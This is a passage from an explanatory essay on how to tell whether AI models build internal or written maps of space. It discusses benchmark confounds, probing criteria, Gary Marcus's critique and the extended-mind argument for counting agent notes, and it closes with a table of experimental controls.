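Counting cells in a picture of a maze is a similar case. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did much better when the image had numbers along its edges. The numbers helped with the task itself if counting cells is part of spatial ability, but only removed an obstacle if counting is part of reading the image. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion favours the second view if the part of the model that fails is separate from the parts that explain its successes. Training only the image-processing parts improved the model's maze scores further, which suggests that the failing part is separate.

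A model may also be unable to do enough computation before it answers. GPT-5.5 failed most maze pictures without reasoning but solved most of them with a little reasoning. Or the model may have a working mechanism that another process disrupts. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still made errors because of answers it had memorised earlier. In a spatial example, the taxi transformer had an accurate map, but interference between intersections sometimes made the map useless.

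Comparisons with people raise the same problem when people and models are tested under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Lampinen re-examined a grammar test where people had beaten language models. The people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *KilometerVision* had a similar mismatch, because people saw far more frames of each clip than the models did.

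People can misuse the distinction to excuse every failure, because a model will eventually succeed with enough help. For example, GPT-5.2's high score on *Theory of Space* when given the true map is not evidence that it can build one. A fair control removes one obstacle but still requires the model to do the spatial work. If a model can read each view correctly, has ample room to reason and may answer in any clear form, but still puts the fountain on the wrong side of the oak, that is good evidence that it has no accurate map of them.

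### Inside the network or on the page

Even with perfect controls, researchers would disagree about whether some successes show that a model has a map, because they disagree about where a map has to be. Li and colleagues require that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover the world model from the network's internal activity. They also require the world model to be "learned" (the same kind of function can't recover it directly from the input), "emergent" (nor from the output), and "causal" (it affects what the network does).

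The first condition excludes more than one might expect. On an open grid with compass moves, the agent's position is a simple sum:

column = starting column + number of "east" moves − number of "west" moves

A linear probe could calculate the column by summing the listed moves, so finding the column in a network's activity would tell us little about the network. The sum fails if walls silently block some moves, or if the moves are "forward" and "turn left", so the same finding is informative in those cases.

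Li and colleagues' best argument for looking inside a model is that people want to know whether good performance will last under new conditions, which they can't learn from a score under the old conditions. The taxi transformers support this. Without detours, the transformer trained on shortest routes and the one trained on random walks were equally good at giving valid routes. But their internal maps differed greatly, and so did their behaviour once detours were introduced.

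In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also requires an internal representation that is persistent, stable and easy to update. His examples are the board in a chess program, the map in a video game and the records in a database. He argues that nobody can point to such a representation in a language model, and that its absence explains why these models make illegal chess moves even though they can recite the rules. He allowed one solid exception, a network trained on the board game Othello. The maze and taxi networks are now further exceptions, but they are also specialised, so they do not rebut his claim about general language models.

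But Marcus's examples are all structures that someone wrote in code, and a language model can write code. Rodionov's agents kept a working simulator of each game they played. If a chess program has a world model because it maintains a board, it is hard to deny that an agent that maintains a simulator has one too, as long as the simulator counts as part of the agent. Marcus regards outside tools such as web search as only a partial remedy.

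The main argument for including such things comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held in 1998 that an outside resource, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's thinking and not just an aid to it. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) turns this into a rule for language agents. An outside memory is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory if using it takes few resources compared with a step of reasoning, and it becomes part of that memory when the program is built to consult it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares the text a language model works from with the paper of someone who can multiply only with a pencil. The person follows the same rules with or without the paper, so it would be odd to conclude that they don't know how to multiply because they fail without it.

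*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) counts a record as part of an agent's world model if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise later actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can read, rerun and check models written as code without having to interpret the network. A written map has the same practical advantage.

The best objection is that an external map changes the task. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), outside memory replaces recall with recognition and retrieval. An agent with a written map has to find the right line and use it, which is a smaller achievement than remembering the layout. The achievement is smaller still if a program drew the map, as in some of the exploration tests.

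The definition of an internal map used here doesn't specify where the agent must store the layout, so notes that a model writes, updates and relies on qualify. The map then belongs to the model and its notes together, and a score obtained with notes is no evidence about the network without them. An experimenter can test whether the agent uses its notes by changing one entry. If the notes now put the fountain at (4,1) and the agent walks there, it was using them. If it still walks to (2,1), it must be relying on something else, perhaps the earlier views or a map of its own.

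### Rival explanations and their controls

| Result | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The model recalls the layout or answer from training | Generate a new random layout for each trial |
| Success | It heads for the goal or follows a wall | Score those rules too, and use layouts that defeat them |
| Success | It adds up its own moves | Ask about two places from separate walks that share one landmark |
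| Success | It looks up earlier views | Delete them and keep only notes the model wrote |
| Success | It keeps a list of named places | Ask for directions and distances between them |
| Success | The probe works out the map itself | Train the same probe on the input, then edit the activity and watch the moves |
| Failure | The model misreads the picture | Test reading separately, and give the same layout as text |
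| Failure | It cannot manage the answer format | Accept several formats, and count unreadable answers separately |
| Failure | It runs out of room to reason | Raise the limit until the score stops rising |
| Failure | It explores badly | Supply a scripted explorer's observations |
| Failure | It has a map but loses its place | Supply its position at every step |
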